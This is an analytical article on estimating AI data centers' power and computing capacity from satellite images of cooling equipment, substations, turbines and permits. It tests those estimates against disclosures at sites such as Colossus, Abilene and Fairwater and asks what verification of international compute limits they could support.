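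Cooling equipment is installed late in construction. In Epoch's timelines, the first detailed image showing it at Madison County dates from March 2025, when workers were still installing chillers and generators. By then the site was 83% of the way from land clearing to first operation, compared with 81% for Abilene's first building and 82% for Colossus 2. The equipment may have gone in somewhat earlier, because detailed images are sporadic, and a substation or a distinctive building design could reveal a site sooner. But an analyst who had no cue and waited for the cooling units would have had about fifteen weeks' warning before first operation at Madison County, thirteen at Abilene and six at Colossus 2.

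That leaves little time to confirm a violation and organise a response, though the warning would still come before most of the computing capacity was installed. At Abilene, the first building held about 127,000 H100e, an eighth of what Epoch estimates the site had thirteen months later.

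## How do analysts get from a satellite image to a number of chips?

The cooling units that appear late in construction are also the best outside measure of a data center's size. Nearly all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat, and a building full of accelerators needs a lot of outdoor equipment to remove it. Analysts count this equipment, estimate how many megawatts of heat it can remove, and divide by the power each chip needs. They can estimate the megawatts from images, but to estimate the number of chips they also have to know what kind the owner installed.

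### Recognising an AI data center

Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling equipment around a building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and a substation. None of these is distinctive alone, since hospitals and hotels have chillers and many factories have substations, but all three around one large, plain building are much stronger evidence of a data center. If the building's edges show only trucks and loading areas, it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

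These features indicate a data center, but not necessarily one built for AI. The best visible clue that it was is how much cooling the building has for its size, because accelerators usually give off far more heat per rack than ordinary servers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses this clue to assess a campus in Inner Mongolia, where only two of the three zones have enough cooling to suggest AI work. A determined state could probably hide the difference in cooling equipment fairly easily, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which notes that some H100s are air-cooled.

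Most of this equipment is recognisable at 50 cm per pixel, but counting fans can require a sharper image. A 5.5-metre cooling tower fan at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, would be 11 pixels wide at 50 cm, but only about half a pixel wide in a Sentinel-2 image. A one-metre chiller fan would be only two pixels wide at 50 cm and about three at 30 cm.

Small sites lack the most recognisable equipment. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that a site with 10,000 H100e, or about 10 MW, would fit in roughly 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. A cooling tower on a building that small would look odd, because only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger ones. Such towers are uneconomic below 5 to 10 MW, so a 1 MW site would probably use air-cooled chillers like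 those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100e would fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units outside.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centers down to about 10 MW if nobody is trying to hide them. They rely on an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Those four ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW, so the classifier's performance between 3.2 and 10 MW is unknown. The sample was also small, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a more determined effort might find smaller sites.

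### From fans to megawatts

To turn a picture of cooling equipment into megawatts, Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and looked for visible characteristics that predict how much heat each one can remove. It settled on the type of equipment, the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the whole unit. The relationship makes physical sense, because more and larger fans move more air. Epoch uses one model for air-cooled chillers and another for cooling towers. At Abilene, for example, its analysts saw a row of rectangular units with 24 fans each and recognised them as air-cooled chillers. They could then estimate the capacity of one unit, multiply by the number of units, and apply two formulas:

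IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system also removes. The system's capacity should therefore be a little higher than the IT power but lower than the total facility power, which includes the electricity that runs the cooling equipment.

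A rule of thumb in SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* suggests the size of this correction. Cooling typically takes 60 to 80% of a data center's non-IT electricity, leaving 20 to 40% for electrical losses, lighting and everything else. At a PUE of 1.2, the non-IT load is 0.2 watts per watt of computing, so these other uses take 0.04 to 0.08 watts. At a PUE of 1.4, they take 0.08 to 0.16 watts. If all of that becomes heat that the cooling system must remove, the cooling overhead is between 1.04 and 1.16. Even a poor guess within that range would change the estimate by only about 10%.

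The capacity of each unit is much less certain. A cooling tower removes more heat when its fans run faster or the outside air is drier, and analysts cannot see either in a photograph. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch's model predicts, although the errors Epoch has measured so far are considerably smaller.

Analysts also have to identify the cooling equipment correctly. Cooling towers evaporate water, which removes far more heat than blowing air over a dry coil, so a tower can cool many more megawatts than a dry unit with similar fans. Epoch initially mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and its model estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. A smaller mistake of this kind might have produced a plausible estimate and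 gone unnoticed.

### The cooling towers at Omaha

The method can be checked at one building at Google's Omaha site. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model gives the towers a total capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW each.

A permit document lists the towers' water capacity as 144,480 gallons per minute. The cooling industry counts 3 gallons per minute as one "cooling tower ton", equal to 15,000 British thermal units per hour, or 4,396 watts. The towers' capacity is therefore 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW. The model's estimate, based on the fans, is within 1% of that.

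Agreement this close is probably partly luck, because the permit figure also depends on an assumption, implied by the industry's conversion, that the towers cool the water by 10 °F (about 5.6 °C). If Google designed them to cool it by 12 °F, the same flow would carry away 20% more heat, or about 254 MW in total. Still, the example suggests that analysts can estimate cooling capacity quite well from a good image when they can identify the equipment.

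Estimating IT power from cooling capacity is harder at this site. With a cooling overhead of 1.1, the formula gives the building about 191 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW for each of the site's three finished buildings. At the peak PUE of 1.2 that Epoch normally assumes for Google, a 79 MW building would need about 95 MW in total. The towers could therefore remove more than twice as much heat as the whole building should produce.

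Google may have installed spare towers, sized them for the hottest days of the year, or left room for more powerful chips later. Cooling equipment sets a ceiling on IT power, and a site may run well below it. Epoch estimates that the three buildings hold 199,000 H100e on 237 MW, but if each building had 191 MW of IT power and the same mix of chips, the site would hold about 480,000.

### Substations, generators and turbines

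Analysts therefore compare the cooling estimate with evidence about the power supply. The most obvious evidence is the substations, which limit how much electricity a site can take from the grid. For example, at xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis, the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), has published what each substation supplies.

In July 2024, MLGW marked up a satellite image, labelling an existing substation with 8 MW and a future one with 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists later noticed a third substation, about the same size as the 150 MW one, and inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. MLGW (2025) confirmed in May that a second new substation was under construction to supply another 150 MW. It reported that xAI was already receiving 150 MW, with 8 MW from the existing substation and 142 MW from the first new one.

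The inference worked largely because the utility had already labelled a similar substation on the same site. Without that label, an analyst would have had the much harder task of judging capacity from the visible transformers and the size of the lot. The contract is the likelier explanation for the difference between 142 and 150 MW. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplies MLGW's power, had approved 150 MW in total, and 8 MW of that already came from the old substation. The Federation of American Scientists instead treats the difference as a sign that images cannot give exact figures.

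Earlier plans could have misled an analyst by more. According to DatacenterDynamics' *Utility firm MLGW defends support of xAI data center in Memphis, Tennessee*, MLGW intended to raise the original 8 MW supply to 50 MW, and xAI would pay for a new substation providing an additional 150 MW. An analyst who added those figures would have estimated a grid supply of 200 MW, a third more than the 150 MW that MLGW said xAI had requested in total and that the site was receiving in 2025.

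A substation near a data center may also serve other customers. Colossus, for example, stands in an industrial park with a steel mill, a power station and a wastewater plant, all of which need their own heavy electrical equipment.

Grid records can also miss a data center that generates its own electricity. In July 2025, the utility MLGW was supplying only about 0.5 MW to the site of Colossus 2, under an ordinary service agreement, and had no new contract with xAI there (MLGW, 2025). The data center was still under construction and did not yet need much power. But it began operating on gas turbines about three months later, and the utility's supply figures would not have shown its size. The only hint from the utility was that xAI had discussed taking between 260 MW and 1.1 GW at the site.

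Turbine permits can fill that gap if the owner keeps to them. In 2024, xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines at the first Colossus. By April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35, according to the Federation of American Scientists. An analyst relying only on the permits would have missed more than half of them. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints and won approval for 15 permanent ones by July. A satellite image from October showed 12.

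Adding a site's turbine capacity to its grid capacity can overestimate its total power. xAI has agreed to use less grid power when local demand is high, so some of its turbines may at times replace grid electricity instead of adding to it. Other owners install turbines to start sooner, then connect to the grid later.

Analysts can also estimate a facility's power from its backup generators, because air-quality permits normally list their number and capacity. A permit for 40 generators of 3 MW each would mean 120 MW of backup supply. Owners often size their backup to support the whole facility at its peak, in which case total facility power would also be about 120 MW. Of that, 86 to 100 MW would be IT power, depending on the peak PUE.

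Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is becoming a less reliable guide to the size of the largest AI data centers, because more of them now have much less backup capacity than peak demand. Some owners may have decided that a training run can stop during a power cut and resume afterwards. An analyst who relied on the generators at such a site would underestimate its size. Permits describe what an owner planned at the time, and plans change, so analysts use images to see how much of the equipment has arrived.

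Because these sources are misleading in different ways, Epoch compares as many as it can find. For Abilene it has six estimates of total facility power per building, some from direct reports and others based on the cooling equipment or the chips. They range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. Several estimates that broadly agree are more convincing than one, unless they all come from the same company statement.

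### From megawatts to chips

Sometimes the owner discloses the number of chips. The developer Crusoe, for example, gave the power capacity and the number of GPUs at Abilene in a company report. Even then, an analyst needs to know what the number refers to. Nvidia's GB200 is a "superchip" that contains two B200 GPUs, so a GB200 NVL72 has 72 GPUs but 36 superchips. A claim of 50,000 GB200s could therefore mean 50,000 or 100,000 GPUs, though in Epoch's experience it usually means 50,000 GPUs.

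More often the number of chips is unknown, and Epoch calculates it from the power:

Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the maximum that one accelerator is designed to draw, and manufacturers generally publish it. The server overhead accounts for the processors, memory and networking equipment in the same server. Epoch adds 14% for other computing equipment, which gives an IT overhead of 1.14. It calculates the server overhead for Nvidia chips from data sheets. For other companies' chips, it uses a combined figure of 1.74 for both overheads, taken from the GB200 NVL72's specifications. Dividing that by 1.14 gives a server overhead of about 1.53.

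A data center needs about 1.74 watts of IT power for every watt that its accelerators draw. Cooling and other losses, at a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, raise the total to between 2.1 and 2.4 watts. More than half of a site's power capacity therefore goes to something other than the accelerators.

The formula requires the chip type, which can't be seen in images taken from outside. Epoch infers it from the data center's owner and the date, using its estimates of which chips each company has bought and assuming that the chips go into service one quarter after sale. For example, it would assume that a Google data center operating in early 2026 used a mix of two TPU generations, the v6e and the v7, and that a Microsoft data center operating by the second quarter of 2025 used Nvidia B200s.

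This approach is reasonable for companies with well-known suppliers, but a company may put its newest chips in one building and older ones in another. The analyst must also identify which company owns the chips. At Ellendale, North Dakota, Applied Digital built the data center, but the accelerators belong to its tenant, CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Ellendale ND* bases its account of the leases partly on a securities filing. A government building a data center in secret would have no reason to make such a filing.

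The table shows how much the chip matters by comparing a hypothetical site with 100 MW of IT power when it contains Nvidia B200s and when it contains Huawei Ascend 910Cs. It uses round figures for each chip's power and speed. The 910C's figures are less certain, and so is its 1.74 overhead, because that number comes from an Nvidia system.

| Step | Nvidia B200 | Huawei Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
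| Chip power (assumed) | 1.0 kW | 0.8 kW |
| IT power per chip, after multiplying by 1.74 | 1.74 kW | 1.39 kW |
| Chips at a 100 MW site | 57,000 | 72,000 |
| 8-bit operations per second per chip (assumed) | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| H100e per chip, after dividing by 1.979 × 10¹⁵ | 2.27 | 0.76 |
| H100e at the site | 131,000 | 54,000 |

The Huawei site has about a quarter more chips but less than half the computing capacity. An error in the estimate of the 910C's power draw would not change this comparison much. The site would have a capacity of about 62,000 H100e if the chip drew 0.7 kW, and about 48,000 H100e if it drew 0.9 kW.

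### Computing capacity per megawatt

Epoch's estimates for real sites differ by even more. The table compares three of its entries from 2026.

| Site | Chips, as estimated by Epoch | IT power | Computing capacity | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | 480 |
| Google Omaha, Nebraska | Several generations of TPU | 237 MW | 199,000 H100e | 840 |
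| CoreWeave Ellendale, North Dakota | Nvidia B200 | 68 MW | 93,000 H100e | 1,370 |

A fourth site, in Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain*, is between Omaha and Ellendale, at about 1,140 H100e per megawatt.

Ellendale has nearly three times as much computing per megawatt as Horinger. A wrong guess about the chips can therefore easily cause a larger error than the estimate of IT power, which Epoch expects to be within a factor of 1.4 at most sites. An analyst who measured Horinger's 170 MW perfectly but assumed it contained B200s would estimate about 233,000 H100e, compared with Epoch's figure of 81,000.

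The comparison may slightly exaggerate the difference between the chips themselves, because Epoch AI lowers its capacity figure for Horinger to account for reports that only about 76% of the area's racks are occupied. Some of Horinger's chips are also the older 910B.

The date matters as well as the manufacturer. Epoch AI lists 79 MW of IT power for every building in Omaha, but estimates more computing capacity in each newer one. The first building opened in April 2024 with about 40,000 H100e, and the second added 48,000 that November. The third, which Epoch estimates began operating in June 2026, added 111,000. Epoch expects a fourth and fifth building in 2028 to add about 304,000 and 401,000. If those projections are right, the fifth building will have ten times the computing capacity of the first with the same power.

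Between the first and third buildings, computing per megawatt rose by a factor of about 1.6 a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the same rate for improvement in chip performance per watt. The match is weak confirmation because the paper's rate comes from Epoch's hardware data, and Epoch infers Omaha's chips from what Google was buying instead of observing them. At this rate, an analyst who misjudges the age of the chips by one year will misestimate the computing by a factor of about 1.6.

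An owner could also replace the chips after analysts have sized the building. If Google refitted Omaha's first building with the same chips as the third, the first building's computing capacity would nearly triple without any increase in power, and the cooling towers and substation could stay as they are. New equipment would have to arrive by truck, but trucks visit every data center. An agreement that limited computing capacity would therefore need some way to track chips after construction, even at sites that analysts had measured well from satellite images.

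More efficient chips also allow more computing to fit in buildings that satellites might miss. A site at Koopmanschap and Barten's limit of about 10 MW would hold 10,000 H100e if each megawatt supports 1,000, almost 14,000 at Ellendale's density, and about 51,000 at the density that Epoch projects for Omaha's fifth building. The last figure is half the size of the leading data centers of mid-2024. Unless detection improves at the same pace as chips, the amount of computing that a hidden site could hold will grow each year.

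### Heim and Pilz's objection

AI computing researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their argument, it is difficult to determine the number of chips, the type of chips or the power consumption from an image.

The Federation of American Scientists agrees that satellites cannot see GPUs or other indoor equipment, but says images can still confirm what a company has built, show how far construction has progressed, and support a broad estimate of capacity. It says pictures of the foundations, taken before the roof goes on, may also show how many rows of racks the owner plans to install. Epoch AI is more confident, and says that images combined with permits and hardware specifications can reveal capacity within "surprisingly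 narrow margins".

Heim and Pilz's objection about power now looks too pessimistic, because Epoch's later cooling model gives useful estimates of how much heat many sites can remove. But these are estimates of capacity, and Heim and Pilz were referring to consumption. A half-empty data center has the same cooling towers as a full one, and at Omaha even estimating IT power from cooling capacity requires other evidence.

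Heim and Pilz are still largely right about chips. An analyst might be able to use rows of racks to estimate how many servers a hall can hold, but not to identify the accelerators in them. Epoch's error margins are narrow mainly where it knows who owns the chips and when the building opened, which it learns mostly from sales figures, filings and company statements.

A state that found an undeclared cluster might know only its date and power. The date would rule out chips that did not yet exist, but the owner could have installed older ones, bought smuggled ones or made its own. A 100 MW site would hold between 48,000 and 137,000 H100e, based on the densities at Horinger and Ellendale. If an agreement set the limit at 10,000 H100e, a full site would be well over it with either kind of chip, and the satellite evidence might be sufficient. If the limit were 100,000, the state would need to find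 out which chips were inside before it could accuse anyone of a violation.

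## How accurate have the estimates for standing data centers proven?

At the few sites where an owner or regulator has published good figures, outside estimates of power have mostly been within about 25% of them. Estimates of computing capacity have had fewer tests and bigger corrections. One correction cut a site's estimated capacity by 45% while barely changing its estimated power.

### Epoch AI's checks of its cooling model

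Epoch AI has learned the true cooling capacity in two cases and calls its estimates for them "near-perfect". For other sites, it had only a reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. Its estimates were between 77% and 118% of those values.

These results probably overstate the model's accuracy. Epoch's analysts adjusted the model using the same reference data after an earlier version had a larger maximum error, and a model usually fits the cases used to adjust it better than new ones. Some of the reference values are also estimates. A value calculated from chips depends on the allowances for servers and networking, so the model's estimate could match it even if both figures were wrong. The near-perfect results are for cooling capacity, which at Google's Omaha site was about twice what the building seems to need.

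The checks also cover only sites where someone disclosed information. Those disclosures often help analysts identify the equipment, so these sites may be easier to estimate than sites without disclosures.

Epoch AI seems to allow for some of this, since its 80% range for IT power is wider than the band the reference cases produced. The range is a factor of 1.4 either way, or 71% to 140% of the true value. If that range is right, about 20 of its 99 sites are off by more than a factor of 1.4. If the errors also follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, roughly one estimate in 120 is off by more than a factor of two. Mistakes such as misidentifying the cooling equipment probably make large errors more common than that.

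### Colossus 2

xAI's Colossus 2 offers a fairer test, because its owner published figures after a satellite had photographed the equipment. The image, taken on 8 September 2025, showed 121 air-cooled chillers, which Epoch AI judged could support 200 MW. SpaceX acquired xAI in early 2026 and filed an amended registration statement, the *S-1/A*, in June as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The filing describes the site's first cluster as about 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 MW of "compute power".

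The chiller estimate of 200 MW was 5% below that. However, the filing does not define compute power, and Epoch AI takes it to mean the AI servers alone. Adding the usual 14% for other computing equipment gives 239 MW of IT power, and the estimate was 16% below that. xAI may have added chillers in the six weeks between the image and the cluster's start. Epoch's timeline also doesn't record when its analysts made the estimate, so hindsight may have influenced it. Even so, the result is good for an estimate based on counting chillers in an image.

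The filing also helps establish how many GPUs the cluster had. Dividing 210 MW by 110,000 processors gives 1.9 kW each. That is enough for one B200 and its share of a server, but not for two B200s, since each draws about 1 kW by itself. Each "processor" is therefore almost certainly a single GPU, which puts the cluster at about 278,000 H100e rather than twice that.

SpaceX gives 130 MW for the first 100,000 H100s at the first Colossus, while Epoch AI lists 139 MW of IT power for the same number. Epoch's figure is 6% too low if SpaceX again counted only the servers, and 7% too high if it counted all the computing equipment. The conversion between chips and power therefore seems sound when analysts know which chip the site uses.

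In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. Epoch published an image showing only about 350 MW of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Five months later, SpaceX put the combined compute power of both Colossus sites at about 1.0 GW. The first site accounts for roughly 0.3 GW of that, so Colossus 2 could not have reached 1 GW in January. A government hiding a cluster would understate its size rather than exaggerate it, but counting the cooling units would test an understated figure too.

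By June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 had enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough turbines for about 900 MW, and it listed the site at 946 MW. The closeness of these figures gives only limited support to the estimates, because the 946 MW came from SpaceX's description of an expansion that the company still expected to complete.

### Six figures for the first Colossus

The cooling estimate for the first Colossus was much less precise. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch's calculations gave 200 to 500 MW and considers this consistent with the published 300 MW, but a range that wide would have matched almost any plausible figure. The estimate also used an image from October 2025, when xAI was replacing the site's chillers with cooling towers, so some of the visible equipment may not have been in use.

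The 300 MW figure was also for a different quantity, the grid power that xAI had requested. Other trackers have published figures for the same site, including Cleanview, which follows data centers and their power supplies, and SemiAnalysis, in its article *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025).

| Source | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| MLGW, the local utility | 300 MW | Grid power requested |
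| Cleanview | about 500 MW | Grid power plus 12 gas turbines |
| Federation of American Scientists | 200–500 MW | Range based on cooling equipment |
| Epoch AI | 340 MW | IT power |
| Ontiveros and colleagues | about 300 MW | Not specified |
| Anthropic, which rents the site | more than 300 MW | Not specified, probably IT power |

Most of the disagreement comes from comparing IT power with total facility power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, 340 MW of IT power needs 476 MW in total, close to Cleanview's 500 MW.

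The chip counts agree even more closely. Anthropic announced in May 2026 that the site had over 220,000 GPUs, and Epoch AI had counted 230,000. This agreement is weak evidence that satellite analysis is accurate, because Epoch's breakdown into 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 B200s relied on Musk's own statements. Ontiveros and colleagues gave essentially the same numbers, possibly from the same posts.

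The trackers disagree about how many GPUs are at Colossus 2. Cleanview puts the number at roughly 550,000, which is what xAI advertised in January. Epoch AI's August estimate of 1.112 million H100 equivalents implies about 440,000 GPUs, which matches the total for the clusters itemised in SpaceX's filing, including the expansion.

### Stargate Abilene

Epoch made six estimates of total facility power per building at Abilene. The highest (190 MW) was 29% above the 147 MW it settled on, and the lowest (139 MW) was 5% below. The spread is fairly narrow, but it adds up across the site's eight buildings. Using the highest estimate would have put the campus at about 1,065 MW of IT power instead of 824 MW. At Abilene's compute per MW, the difference equals about 300,000 H100e, or three of the leading data centers of mid-2024.

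Later evidence supports the lower figure. In September 2026, an Oracle executive said that six of the eight buildings represented 618 MW, or 103 MW each. Epoch's database then listed about 105 MW of IT power per building, 2% more, according to Epoch AI's revision log, *AI data centers updates*. The database now uses 103 MW, which Epoch AI notes that the developer, Crusoe, had also reported earlier. Oracle's statement therefore shows that two companies in the same project agree. The statement is a weak test of what analysts could have worked out from images alone, because some of Epoch's six estimates came from direct reports of power capacity.

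Epoch AI was less accurate about how many buildings were running. According to its *Changelog*, it had expected four to be operating by 1 April 2026, but a post by Oracle on 22 April implied that only two were, so its figure for the site's current capacity was about twice the true one. In the autumn its count was too low. Oracle said on 10 September that it had delivered six buildings, but Epoch AI's database still showed four until 28 October.

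### The misread condensers at Fairwater

The largest known error came when Epoch AI mistook condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 GW for one building. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now lists that building at 369 MW of IT power, so the first estimate was about four times too high.

Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) put each building at around a gigawatt, but described its Fairwater figures as more speculative than others. Epoch's current estimate implies 440 to 520 MW for the first building, including cooling, which is about half the earlier figure. Microsoft has since redesigned much of the campus, but the first building's cooling equipment already looked complete in September 2025, so the redesign can't explain much of the reduction.

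Epoch AI no longer lists the cooling model among its evidence for Fairwater. Its estimate relies on filings, company statements and assumptions about Microsoft's chips. Epoch's figures for the first two buildings imply 880 to 1,030 MW, well below the 1,480 MW of Microsoft load that the regional grid operator was planning for in the area in 2026. Epoch may still be right, because companies often ask for more grid power than they will use at first.

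### Amazon's missing fans

Epoch AI can't use its cooling model on Amazon's standard buildings, which lack obvious outdoor fans. Its *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists the cooling at that Indiana site as "Unknown" and bases its estimate on permits, chip efficiency and press reports. This gap is serious because New Carlisle is the second-largest known AI data center by IT power, at 1,037 MW.

The estimate has still held up reasonably well. In October 2025, the chief executive of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that the seven buildings then operating had a capacity of 300,000 H100e, or about 450,000 Trainium2 chips, which is 10% below the chief executive's figure.

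A second tracker gets similar results. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the site reached 500 MW in June 2025 and passed 1 GW in March 2026. Epoch's figures for those months are 398 and 910 MW of IT power. If Cleanview is counting total facility power, then at a peak PUE of 1.2 the comparable Epoch figures are 478 and 1,092 MW, close to Cleanview's. The two estimates may not be independent, because both trackers may have used the same permits.

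Epoch AI lists 284 MW for five buildings at Amazon's site near Canton, Mississippi. That is about 57 MW each, the same as for the first seven buildings at New Carlisle. Epoch AI apparently used the same per-building figure for both sites, which is sensible for a standard design. But an error in that figure would affect both estimates, and comparing the sites would not reveal it.

Where there are no fans to count, floor area could in principle be used to estimate capacity. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* covers 403 American sites and finds an average of about 1,600 watts of total capacity per square metre of floor. That falls within the range of published industry figures, which its researchers treat as a plausibility check, not as validation. They also warn that newer AI buildings can be much denser. The data center planned at Ajman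 would have about 1,000 watts per square metre, while Koopmanschap and Barten's hypothetical 10 MW site would have about 5,000. Because density varies so much, floor area can expose an absurd estimate like the one for Fairwater but can't give an accurate figure for a site's capacity.

### Corrections to the chips

The clearest example of an error in chip type is a Huawei data center in Wuhu, in eastern China. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the site's computing capacity by 45%, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while its estimate of the site's power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch had assumed that the site contained about 101,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs. It now thinks there are about 173,000 chips of four kinds, nearly half of them H20s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The revision shows how much the capacity estimate depends on which chips are assumed, but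 the new mix is also an estimate, so the new figure may be wrong too.

Identifying the owner can matter just as much. In October, Epoch AI tentatively named Meta as the owner of the chips planned for a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. In its estimate, it replaced some of those chips with an older model and reduced the projected capacity by 39%, from 3.67 million to 2.25 million H100e.

Epoch AI misjudged which buildings at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio were for AI. It lowered its projected total for the site from 1.2 to 1.0 million H100e in April 2026, after an industry expert familiar with the project said that six of the buildings it had counted did not belong in the estimate. An analyst looking for an undeclared cluster would probably not have access to such an expert.

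### How the errors combine

An analyst estimates computing capacity by multiplying IT power by the computing per megawatt, so errors in the two also multiply. The table shows what an unfamiliar site might contain if the analyst estimates 100 MW and the true figure is within a factor of 1.4 of that. The columns use Epoch's estimates of computing per megawatt at three real sites.

| True IT power | Huawei chips, as at Horinger | Google TPUs, as at Omaha | Nvidia B200s, as at Ellendale |
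|---|---|---|---|
| 71 MW | 34,000 H100e | 60,000 H100e | 98,000 H100e |
| 100 MW | 48,000 H100e | 84,000 H100e | 137,000 H100e |
| 140 MW | 67,000 H100e | 118,000 H100e | 192,000 H100e |

The largest value is 5.6 times the smallest, but the two errors will rarely both be that large and in the same direction. Suppose the analyst picks a density midway between Horinger's and Ellendale's, about 810 H100e per megawatt, and there is an 80% chance that the true density lies between theirs. If the two errors are independent, the central estimate is 81,000 H100e, with an 80% chance that the true figure is within a factor of about 1.9, or between 43,000 and 151,000. If the analyst knew which chips the data center used, the factor would be 1.4.

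The errors can also cancel out. An analyst who overestimates the power and underestimates the chips may get the total right, so matching a disclosed total does not prove that either step was correct.

### What size of limit this could support

To avoid accusing a compliant neighbour, a state would act only when its estimate was well above the agreed limit. A wider margin means that a violation must be larger before the state can reliably detect it. The table shows how large, based on the errors above and again assuming that they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

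| Limit on a single site | Estimate that would wrongly implicate 10% of sites exactly at the limit | Estimate that would wrongly implicate 1% | True size that the 1% standard catches nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW of IT power | 140 MW | 184 MW | 260 MW |
| 100,000 H100e, chips known | 140,000 | 184,000 | 260,000 |
| 100,000 H100e, chips unknown | 187,000 | 310,000 | 580,000 |

The 10% standard is too loose for routine use, because about ten of every hundred sites exactly at the limit would look like violations. Under the 1% standard, a state that did not know which chips a site used could reliably detect only sites at nearly six times the limit or more.

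Estimates this rough could support a rule meant to stop very large clusters if its drafters set the limit well below the size that worries them. With a limit of 10,000 H100e, a monitoring state could reliably prove a violation only at about 58,000 H100e, or a site of around 70 MW at the middling density. It might find smaller sites but be unable to show that they exceeded the limit. The same estimates could not enforce a cap if a cheater could benefit from exceeding it by 20% or even 50%. The 1972 limits on launchers were easier to verify because analysts could count launchers one by one.

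A limit on power would avoid the uncertainty about chips, though it would permit more computing each year as chips improved. A mistake like the one at Fairwater would be a problem for either kind of limit. Overestimating by a factor of four would make a compliant site of 100,000 H100e look like one of 400,000, enough to fail even the strictest standard in the table. Before accusing anyone, a state would therefore want a second measure of the site's power that does not depend on identifying the cooling units, such as one based on its substation or turbines.

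## How much announced capacity is built late or never built?

Analysts can check their estimate of a standing data center against its cooling units and substation, but for a planned one they rely mostly on what the developer says. Developers announce far more capacity than they build on time. One widely quoted count in early 2026 found that only about a third of the capacity due that year was under construction, although rival trackers think that figure is much too low. Projects already under construction are more reliable, but they get delayed too. Epoch AI expected five of them to reach 1 GW between January and July 2026. None did so on time, and two still have not.

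### Requests for grid power

A company planning a large data center in the United States normally asks a utility or grid operator for power well before it builds, and the request joins a queue. Asking costs very little compared with building, so a developer that does not know which utility can supply it soonest may ask several and build in only one place. The same data center can therefore appear in the queues more than once. Other developers ask before they have land, money or a customer. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) describes "phantom data centers," for which developers seek power without firm plans to build.

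The queue for large new loads in the United States passed half a terawatt by December 2025 and a full terawatt by June 2026, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, a SemiAnalysis article by Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026). A terawatt is about fifty times the 20.4 GW of total facility power that Epoch AI estimates for all 99 sites in its database.

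Texas is the extreme case. In April 2026 its grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing requests for more than 410 GW, nearly five times the grid's record demand. Data centers made up about 357 GW of this. Knuhtsen and colleagues judge 311 GW of the data center requests to be phantom, which leaves about one-eighth. Their firm sells its own forecasts, and others might classify the requests differently. But any sensible classification would exclude most of them, because Texas is not going to add four times its current grid capacity in a few years.

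A Texas law, Senate Bill 6, has since made it harder to request a grid connection. Developers must document that they control a site, pay at least $100,000 for a study, and accept that the grid operator can cut their power in some circumstances. Speculative requests slowed. A gigawatt of AI data center capacity costs tens of billions of dollars, so any developers deterred by such modest conditions cannot have had serious plans to build.

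### How much is under construction

Public announcements predict construction somewhat better, but still not well. Sightline Climate (2026), a market research firm, counted 190 GW announced since 2024 at 777 data centers of more than 50 MW each. At least 16 GW of that was due in 2026, but by early March developers were building only about 5 GW of it. The other 11 GW had only been announced, and construction typically takes 12 to 18 months.

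The share for 2027 is similar. Developers had started on 6.3 GW of the 21.5 GW due that year, according to CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026), which relays Sightline's figures from other news outlets. It also relays the consultancy Wood Mackenzie's estimate that 33% of 241 GW of disclosed capacity is under active development, a looser test than construction.

Data center projects were often late in 2025, even though nearly 6 GW came online that year, a record according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Semafor, citing Sightline's research, reported that 26% of the 110 projects due that year were late and another 10% quietly changed their target dates.

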